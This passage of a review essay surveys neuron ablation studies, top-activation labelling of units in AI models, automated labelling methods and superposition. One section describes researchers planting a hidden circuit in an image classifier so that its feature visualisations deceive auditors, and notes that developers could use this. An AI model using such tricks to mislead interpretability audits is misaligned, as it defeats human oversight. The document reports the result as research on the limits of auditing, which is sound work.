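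The chip has much less redundancy than a brain, which limits the comparison. Jonas and Kording also say that studying tuning is arguably more justified in brains, whose areas are more strongly modular. Whether the chip can still start a game is a crude test of behaviour, and Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation.

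### Removing units from image networks

In an artificial network, researchers can silence one unit, test the network on thousands of images and then restore the unit. The network's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn to work around the damage.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this method on networks that sort images into classes. They measured each unit's class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

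selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the correlation, because units in early layers were less selective and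 removing them did more damage.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its highly selective units, or through the inputs that most excite single units, "may be misleading". But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, so a unit that responded to wheels in several classes of vehicle could get a low selectivity score.

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreeing with the measurements but disputing what they meant. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

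The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Removing a unit can also slightly improve accuracy on other classes, which makes the drop in the average even smaller.

The bed unit was one of many such cases. Removing any one of over half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on at least one class. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop on the worst-affected class, but selectivity was still a poor predictor of the effect on overall accuracy.

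The worst-affected of 365 classes will nearly always show some damage, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing a unit with removing a random direction. They rotated the layer's activity space at random, removed one of the new directions and rotated the space back. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a unit did. The units therefore seem to be more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of units.

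Both experiments removed units from networks that had learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of the units:

loss = classification error − α · average selectivity

A negative α pushes selectivity down during training, and a positive α pushes it up. The table shows the results for a ResNet18 network trained on small photographs.

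| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | not significantly different from ordinary training |
| 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

In a second network, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty didn't act on. To check, they searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. Those sums also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers.

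This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need as much class selectivity as they normally learn, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. A network trained with the penalty might recognise bedrooms well without a bed unit, even though the network that Zhou and colleagues studied clearly relied on its bed unit.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons does more harm early in training than later. Selective units might therefore help a network start learning, but Leavitt and Morcos's results suggest it can learn well with fewer of them.

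### Does the pattern hold in language models?

Recent experiments on language models usually remove a large group of neurons at once, which makes an effect easier to see. Some groups chosen for their selectivity strongly influence the model's answers, but many don't.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied models that can take speech as input. The models had to judge from a person's description of a picture whether that person was cognitively healthy or impaired. The team measured how much more often each neuron was active when the model correctly gave one answer than when it correctly gave the other, and removed the 0.5% with the largest difference. Repeating this across five models and several kinds of input gave 24 groups of neurons.

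Only seven of the 24 groups, when removed, shifted the models' answers significantly more than random groups of the same size from the same layers. Removing one of these seven, a group linked to the answer "healthy" in one model, reversed 88% of that model's correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random groups.

The team also trained linear readouts to detect impairment from the neurons' activations, and scored them with the measure that underlies choice probability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readouts scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on one set of recordings, but readouts of randomly chosen neurons did about as well. The models' own answers scored only 0.67 to 0.84. Information about the diagnosis was spread widely through the models, while a few small groups of neurons had a disproportionate influence on the answer. Knowing that a neuron carried the information therefore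 did little to predict whether removing it would affect the answer.

Another approach is to choose neurons by their estimated causal effect. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of similar problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two problems by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation. For a linear readout, this score is the change in response multiplied by the readout weight, which selectivity leaves out.

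They then took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for a task and replaced their activations with those from the other version of each problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain (such as formal or social reasoning), but by only 2.5% on tasks in different domains. These models therefore contain neurons with specialised causal roles. However, Han and colleagues didn't choose the neurons by their preferred inputs, so the result is not evidence that a label based on those inputs would identify the same roles.

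*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two rankings of neurons in 17 models, one by how strongly the neurons respond to a language and the other by their estimated causal effect. The rankings diverged, because a neuron can be very active for a language without the model depending on it. Most models had some neurons that mattered more for one language than another, but the choice of ranking affected which language that was and how clean the separation looked.

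The choice of control group matters too. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that, across 20 models, units selective for reasoning about other people's beliefs were generally causally involved in understanding implied meanings. But it compared them with the least active units. Removing a unit that hardly responds can't change much, since w·r is small whatever the weight, so this test is easier to pass than a comparison with random units or with units as active as the selective ones.

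Even when the damage falls where the selectivity would suggest, it can be small. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, removed neurons that distinguished between two senses of a word, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. The absolute changes in output were tiny in all the models. Removing these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing matched groups of other neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

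*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoder features that each responded to a particular name. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 units on sentences where the answer was that feature's name, and had almost no effect on other sentences. The model still gave the right name 98.4% of the time when the five most selective features were removed together.

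Both findings from the image networks therefore seem to hold up reasonably well. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing the unit lowers a model's overall performance, but when removing a selective unit does lower performance, it often does so on the unit's preferred inputs.

### Why removal can mislead

A unit can have a role even if removing it alone has no effect. Suppose two neurons both respond with 10a, and a readout adds their responses and compares the sum with a threshold of 5. When a is present, the sum is 20. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 10, so the readout still works, and an experimenter who tests one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both makes the readout fail. Leavitt and Morcos give this kind of redundancy as one reason single-unit experiments had produced conflicting results.

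Later stages can also make up for damage, even without learning. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that the later layers of some language models made up for damage to neurons in earlier layers.

The opposite mistake is to overestimate a unit's role in a task because removing it impairs performance. Silencing one brain area can disturb another that depends on its input, and the second area may be the one that matters for the task. Neurologists call this remote effect diaschisis. Similarly, setting a neuron in an AI model to zero can disrupt later layers by giving them an input they never normally receive. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier experiment that was reported to have found a "language network" in language models. It argues that removing a few neurons with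 unusual activations could have caused the damage, whether or not those neurons had anything to do with language.

A response can also lie in a direction that the readout ignores. For example, two neurons might respond as P = 10a + 8b and Q = 8b, while a readout computes P − Q and applies a threshold of 5. The last two columns show the readout's sum when an experimenter fixes Q at zero or at its average value of 4.

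| Condition | P | Q | P − Q | Sum with Q at 0 | Sum with Q at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| a only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| b only | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Both | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Both neurons respond to b, and Q's activity is enough to decode it perfectly. But b raises both neurons' activity by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it and the readout depends only on a. In activity space, changing b moves the point in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

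Setting Q to zero makes the readout wrongly report a in the "b only" condition. An experimenter might conclude that Q represents a, although Q doesn't respond to a. In this readout, Q removes the effect of b on P, which isn't obvious from either Q's label or the error.

If the experimenter fixes Q at its average instead, the readout gets all four conditions right, and Q looks unnecessary. But in the CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

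A better test would remove the direction instead of the neuron. The experimenter would hold P + Q at its average of 13 and leave P − Q alone. Both neurons would then depend only on a and carry no information about b, but the readout's sum would be unchanged. This would show that the readout wasn't using b. Researchers can edit an AI model's activations this precisely, but muscimol silences all the neurons it reaches.

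## How well do top-activation labels describe units in AI models?

Researchers usually have a label for a unit in an AI model before they edit or silence it, and most labels are based on the inputs that activate the unit most. These labels are more trustworthy when the inputs that produce weaker activations resemble the top ones.

Suppose a unit in a language model fires on 10,000 of the 10 million tokens in a corpus. Its label fits 95 of the 100 strongest firings, but only 10% of the other 9,900:

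95 + 0.10 × 9,900 = 1,085

The label therefore fits only 10.9% of the unit's firings, although anyone who looked at the top 100 would think it nearly perfect.

### How the test examples change the score

A label can be wrong in two ways. The unit may fire on text that the label doesn't fit, or it may not fire on text that the label does fit. For example, if the label fits 2,170 tokens in the corpus and the unit fires on 1,085 of them, the unit responds to only half of the tokens its label describes.

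A common way to test a label is to mix examples that activate the unit with examples that don't, then measure how often someone can tell them apart using only the label. The table shows the expected results when there are equal numbers of each.

| Firing examples | Silent examples | Correct on firing examples | Correct on silent examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the top 100 | Random tokens | 95% | 99.99% | 97% |
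| From the top 100 | Half random, half chosen to fit the label | 95% | 50% | 72% |
| From all firings | Random tokens | 11% | 99.99% | 55% |
| From all firings | Half random, half chosen to fit the label | 11% | 50% | 30% |

The unit and the label are the same in every row. Random silent tokens make the label look good because only 1,085 of the 9.99 million silent tokens fit it, so a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one.

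Counting every firing equally may understate how well the label fits, since a weak firing usually has less effect on later layers. The label fits 18% of the unit's total activation if the top 100 firings are on average ten times as strong as the rest, and 53% if they are a hundred times as strong. How much the mismatch matters therefore depends on how quickly activations fall off below the top, which a list of top examples doesn't show.

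### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Some early evidence that these labels can mislead came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looked coherent, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt the label it suggested.

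To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions in activity space. A coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role, because arbitrary mixtures of neurons produce equally coherent lists.

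Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset are therefore often neighbours, which is why they resemble one another. Similarly, the "best" face for a face cell depends on which photographs are shown.

For some neurons, perhaps including neuron 221, only one of the datasets may have contained the real preferred stimulus. But in 38% of comparisons between two datasets, the top ten activations covered overlapping ranges, so neither dataset had clearly stronger examples.

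Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every hypothesis on several datasets. This would have exposed the problem with neuron 221. But it wouldn't help with the invented unit above if the label fitted the top examples in every dataset and failed on examples that activate the unit less strongly.

### GPT-4's labels under stricter tests

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and most of the labels scored poorly even on the researchers' own test. A little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which they took to mean that a label accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. They also pointed out that their labels don't describe how a neuron's activity affects what the model does next. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

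*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a stricter test of the best of these labels. The researchers randomly chose 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8, of which there were roughly 1,700 by their count. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the label. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fit that text.

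On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Still, GPT-4's labels contained real information, because they scored 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

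Among these 300 neurons, a label's original score didn't predict how well it did on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). The original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a correlation, but a bigger problem is how Bills and colleagues calculated them. They used ten passages for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random passages will contain it and reveal the error.

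The Stanford team also tested the use claim by swapping activations between inputs. In such a test, a researcher gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but sets the chosen neurons to the values they have when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. The team's tasks involved unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task, they selected neurons labeled with the relevant concept.

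On most tasks, altering neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as altering random neurons. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance, but neurons whose measured activity closely followed the concept did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the relevant neurons existed, but the labels were a poor way to find them. The team never found a task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so even a perfect label for one neuron might not have passed this test.

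Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". It's unclear whether a label such as "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, and a neuron could fit the label on one reading but not the other.

### Synthesised images that take a different route

A synthesised image avoids the vagueness of words, but it can mislead in another way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed how to make such images wrong on purpose. They added a small circuit to the image classifier Inception-V1 to detect whether an input was a photograph or a synthesised image. The network's output units behaved normally for photographs, but their synthesised images could show another unit's class or even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to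 68.7%.

A developer could use this trick to mislead an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network, an unmodified Inception-V1, treats synthesised images and photographs differently. Each unit in the network's last layer corresponds to one class, and they synthesised an image for each of these units. They then compared the activity that the image and photographs produced in every earlier layer. On their scale, two photographs of the same class have an average similarity of 1, and two photographs of different classes have an average similarity of 0.

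Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images had similarity scores close to 0. In those layers, a synthesised cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. The synthesised images do activate their units strongly, so the peak claim holds, but they do so largely through different units from those that photographs activate, so they are a poor guide to how the network recognises a real cat.

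Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that would apply to a perfect method. Even if an observer knows a unit's best and worst inputs and its exact response to each, this doesn't guarantee a useful prediction for any other input. Two invented units show why. Let x and y be the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and let the units respond with

9x + y and x + 9y

Both units respond with 10 when both pixels are bright and 0 when both are dark, so the same images activate them most and least. When only the first pixel is bright, one unit responds with 9 and the other with 1. Someone who knows only the highest and lowest responses can do no better than guess 5 for both units.

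The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical units in trained networks are this unpredictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend looking at ordinary photographs alongside the synthesised images. They consider synthesised images useful for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming it.

### Different concepts at different strengths

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to fix particular gaps in top-activation labels. One gap is that these labels leave out mid-range activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded how strongly neurons in several language models responded to texts on different topics. Each neuron's activations for a given topic roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different topics often had different centres. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B responded to ordinary business news with activations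 near the middle of its range for business stories. Stories near the upper end of that range were often about technology companies, while those near the lower end tended to involve world affairs. A label based only on the strongest examples could easily miss the typical ones.

Their method, NeuronLens, assigns each topic a range of activations:

range = μ ± 2.5σ

Here μ is the neuron's mean activation for the topic and σ is the standard deviation. To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one topic without affecting the others. They set the chosen neurons to zero either all the time or only when the neurons' activations fell in the target topic's range. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

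| Model and texts | Target topic, always zero | Target topic, zero in range | Other topics, always zero | Other topics, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopaedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges reduced the damage to other topics by up to 14 points in GPT-2 and 25 points in Llama, with almost no loss of effect on the target. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 without them.

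But the other topics in Llama still lost 48 to 66 points, so the ranges are far from separate. This can happen even when a neuron responds differently to each topic. If its activations for two topics have the same spread and their means are two standard deviations apart, the range for one topic also contains 69% of the activations for the other. Some of the improvement may also come from setting neurons to zero less often, regardless of what the ranges represent.

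NeuronLens needs texts that people have already sorted by topic, so it can show where a known concept falls in a neuron's range but can't discover concepts outside those topics.

### Several descriptions for one unit

A unit with several unrelated meanings needs more than one label. Kopf and colleagues published a method called PRISM in 2025 that can provide several. As Haider and colleagues describe it, PRISM collects the inputs that activate a unit most, sorts them into clusters, and has a language model summarise the clusters. This works for meanings that all appear among the strongest activations. But if a unit responds strongly to legal documents and moderately to recipes, the collection may contain no recipes.

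*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces CircuitLens, a method that changes both how examples are chosen and how they are grouped. It divides a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and samples 100 examples, favouring the rarer, stronger activations but still covering the rest. It then groups the examples by which earlier features and attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) contributed to the activation. Two passages on different subjects can therefore end up in the same group if the model processed them in the same way.

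The method found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21. A single short label would probably leave out a lot about features in the later layers. However, the counts depend on the clustering algorithm's settings, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues think better settings would sometimes merge clusters.

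The grouping helped explain one feature in layer 12, which fired strongly on a variety of words with no obvious connection. When the team kept only the earlier tokens that had contributed through attention, they found that the feature responded to things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words such as "the", "this" or "former".

This problem may be widespread. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced what caused their strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained those activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, someone who reads a few words around each highlighted token may not see what made the neuron fire.

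### Testing a label before accepting it

Better examples still leave a language model to guess what they have in common. FADE, an evaluation method that Puri and colleagues introduced in 2025, helps to show where the guess goes wrong. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe its four measures:

- Clarity: can a language model use the label to write text that activates the unit?
- Responsiveness: does the unit activate more on text that matches the label than on random text?
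- Purity: does the unit activate mainly on text that matches the label?
- Faithfulness: does changing the unit's activity push the model's output in the direction the label implies?

The invented unit at the start would probably do well on the first two measures and badly on purity. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also report Puri's finding that features of sparse autoencoders are often hard to label because they are so specific. The labelling model either misses the exact trigger or produces a label too vague to be useful.

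One remedy is to test possible labels during the labelling itself. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system that works more like an experimenter:

1. GPT-5 reads ten top-activating passages and proposes four explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes new text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right.
3. The system runs the text through the model and measures the feature's activation.
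4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or designs another test.

For one feature, the existing label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", the feature didn't respond, and the label was narrowed to "can't". Another feature had a label about synchronising threads in computer programs. SAGE confirmed that it responded to locks in several programming languages but not to a sentence about the lock on a door.

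Han and colleagues compared SAGE with labels in the style of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels for features in many models, on 120 features across three models. With SAGE, the average score for writing text that activates the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the score for predicting activations on new text rose from 0.64 to 0.71. SAGE is much better at identifying a reliable trigger but only a little better at describing when the feature fires in general. The results for individual layers are rough because the study tested only ten features per layer.

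In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of feedback to train a labelling model. Their model receives the feature's direction in activity space instead of example passages, and proposes several labels. Another model writes text from each label, and training favours the label whose text activates the feature most. The table shows percentage scores for writing text that activates the feature, in two layers of each model.

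| Model | Default Neuronpedia labels | Neuronpedia labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 and 28 | 40 and 49 | 46 and 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 and 28 | 56 and 50 | 58 and 52 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38 and 16 | 44 and 19 | 54 and 27 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, wrote the default labels. In the first two rows, most of the improvement came from having a stronger model write them, so some of the bad results for top-activation labels are due to the labelling model rather than to the use of top activations. In the larger Gemma model, though, the stronger labelling model helped much less, and even the best labels did badly in one of the two layers.

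Training on activations also favors descriptions of a feature's peak, because each label is rewarded for the single strongest activation that its text produces. In one case, the default label described web development, and text based on it didn't activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart, and its text produced an activation of 135.5, well above the maximum of 80.6 listed for that feature. But if a feature has a second, weaker meaning, a label that leaves it out could get an equally high reward.

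### What the unit does next

Many of these methods still describe a unit by what activates it. In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used evidence of how the unit's activity affects the model's output. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the model's internal state. Multiplying the output weights by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens gives one number per token, and the neuron directly promotes the tokens with the highest numbers.

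In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) found that labels based on both kinds of evidence did better than labels based on either one alone. Even in simple cases, evidence about what activates a feature can't replace evidence about how it affects the model's output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "on" and certain verbs, but mainly leads the model to write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label written from the feature's top examples would omit this effect and mention only the words that activate it.

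The SAEExplainer team (He and colleagues) used a score from Gur-Arieh's work to measure how well labels reflect a feature's effect on the output. Their labels beat the default ones by 4 to 15 points across the six layers tested. The improvement was smaller than for text that activates the feature, perhaps because training rewarded only activation.

Besides directly promoting tokens, a unit can affect the output through later units that respond to it, and this may be the main effect of a unit in an early layer. Arora and colleagues tried to capture such effects by tracing each neuron's contribution through the rest of the model to the possible next tokens. They then grouped neurons with similar causes and effects, and had a language model describe the groups. In a task about the capitals of US states, they compared these descriptions with human ones for eight groups. Predictions of the groups'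 effects on the output had an average correlation with the measured effects of 0.81 when based on the language model's descriptions and 0.65 when based on human ones. For the causes of the groups' activity, the two kinds of description did about equally well, at 0.77 and 0.78.

A group matches how readouts work better than a single unit does, because a readout combines many units. However, the descriptions apply to one task, and the same neurons might fall into different groups in another.

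### Reading a unit's role from its connections

A model's weights are the same for every input, so a label based on them doesn't depend on which examples a researcher collected. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' other method, WeightLens, works on transcoders. These are networks trained to reproduce what one layer of a model computes, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has one list of numbers that determines what it reads and another that determines what it writes. The strength of the direct connection from an earlier feature to a later one is

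activation of the earlier feature × (what it writes · what the later feature reads)

For example, if the earlier feature writes (2, 0, 1) and the later one reads (3, 5, −1), the product is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, so each unit of activation in the earlier feature adds 5 to the later feature's input. WeightLens identifies unusually strong connections between features, as well as tokens that connect directly to the feature. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

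This check succeeded for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. For those features, the labels were at least as good as top-activation labels on clarity and responsiveness, even though no language model wrote them. Top-activation labels scored higher on purity, probably because many features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens can't describe. All the methods scored low on faithfulness, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the model.

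WeightLens fails on most features in two of the three models, and ordinary top-activation labels also do badly on those features. Both methods seem to work best on features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, applies a similar idea to neurons, splitting up their weights without using example text. When the team converted each neuron's weights into one score per token, neurons with a single clear meaning tended to have a few very high scores and many near zero. Such scores have high kurtosis, a statistic that increases when a distribution has a few extreme values. ROTATE searches for directions close to the neuron's weights but with higher kurtosis. After finding one, it hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. Each direction, which the team calls a channel, should correspond to one of the neuron's meanings.

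To check the channels, they matched each of a neuron's top inputs to the channel that aligned with it best. Removing that channel from the neuron's weights brought the neuron's activation on those inputs close to zero, while removing other channels changed it very little. The test partly guarantees this result, since removing the best-aligned channel should change the activation most. A second test, which avoids this problem, gave a language model an input and five descriptions, one from the matching channel and four from other neurons. The model picked the right description 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features that aligned with the neuron did worse, at 36% to 49%.

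Avrahamy and colleagues combined ROTATE's channel descriptions for each neuron into one, then had a language model judge which of two descriptions better explained an activation. For inputs ranked from 100 to 500 in activation, ROTATE beat the best available top-activation labels 63% to 69% of the time. For the top 100, it nearly tied with labels that combined top examples and promoted tokens, so its advantage was largest where top-activation labels have the least evidence.

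Even so, ranks 100 to 500 are fairly near the top, and would cover just 4% of the firings in the invented unit that fires 10,000 times. The experiment shows that weights can improve descriptions of activations slightly below the peak. It does not show how well weights describe the weak activations that make up most of a unit's firings.

### The best possible formula for an image unit

In image models, researchers can replace loose descriptions with logical formulas such as "(cat or car) and white". They start from photographs in which people or programs have marked the location of each concept. A formula gets a high score if the places that match it coincide with the places where the unit is active:

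score = area that matches both / area that matches either

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, and a formula covers 60 of these and 50 others. The score is 60/150, or 0.4. Adding "or" lets a formula include several meanings, and adding "and not" can exclude cases that a plain label would wrongly cover.

There are too many formulas to test them all, so earlier methods kept only a few promising short ones and extended those. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, guarantee the best result by ruling out large groups of formulas without testing each one. When concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the explanations from earlier methods were not the best available.

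This removes one source of error, but the formula is optimal only for a particular list of concepts and range of activations. Researchers commonly use the top 0.5% of activations, and a formula guaranteed to be optimal for that range can still describe the other 99.5% badly. The method works for any range, so a researcher could find separate formulas for weak, middling and strong activations.

### Why people still use labels

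The strongest argument for top-activation labels is that they are cheaper than any equally readable alternative. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. That is roughly a tenth of a cent to half a cent per feature. An expensive method like SAGE is easier to justify for a few hundred interesting features than for every feature in a model.

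Other people can also check the predictions that a label implies. The Stanford team could show that GPT-4's labels were wrong about half the time only because the labels were specific enough to test. A picture of the image that most activates a unit is much harder to refute if it comes with no claim about what the unit responds to.

Mediocre labels may be good enough for finding candidate features. Suppose a model has a million features, 100 of which respond to medical advice, and a search of the labels returns 200 features, 50 of them relevant. The search has missed half the relevant features, and three quarters of its results are wrong, so the labels would be a poor description of the model. But the researcher can test 200 features instead of a million, and one in four will be relevant instead of one in 10,000.

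The same search is much less useful for showing that something is absent. If it had returned nothing, the model might still have had features that responded moderately to medical advice, or features whose labels described the wrong part of their activity. An auditor who searches for "deception" and finds no such label learns very little about whether the model represents deception.

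## Do sparse features or whole-activation descriptions fix the problem?

Even a careful label won't help much if the unit is the wrong thing to describe. A model may store a concept along a direction in activity space that runs between its neurons' axes, in which case no neuron's label will match the concept. Interpretability researchers have tried to solve this by labelling learned features instead of neurons. More recently, some have described all of a layer's activity at one point in a text instead of labelling individual units.

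### Three features in two neurons

The usual argument for learned features is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by storing three colours in two neurons, along directions 120° apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

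The network multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. To read a feature back, a decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

| Active at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red reads as | Green reads as | Blue reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
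| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only red is active, at strength 1, the totals are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other colours, so setting negative totals to zero recovers red exactly. When red and green are both active, each lowers the other's total by half its own strength. If red has a strength of 1 and green 0.5, red's total is 0.75 and green's is 0, so green is missed. If all three colours are active at equal strength, every total is 0, just as when none is active.

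These errors matter less if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active. Suppose the three features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs. Only about 1% of inputs with any active feature then have more than one. If each feature is active on 30% of inputs, that share rises to about a third.

Larger networks can also use directions that overlap much less. For n features in d neurons, the largest overlap between two directions of length 1 is at least

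√((n − d) / (d·(n − 1)))

This gives 0.5 for three features in two neurons, but only 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons. Small overlaps can be positive as well as negative, so the decoder also has to subtract a small constant before it sets negative values to zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for suitable directions and features that are either on or off, this decoder can identify any set of up to order √d active features. It can identify many more if the features are active at random and occasional failures are acceptable.

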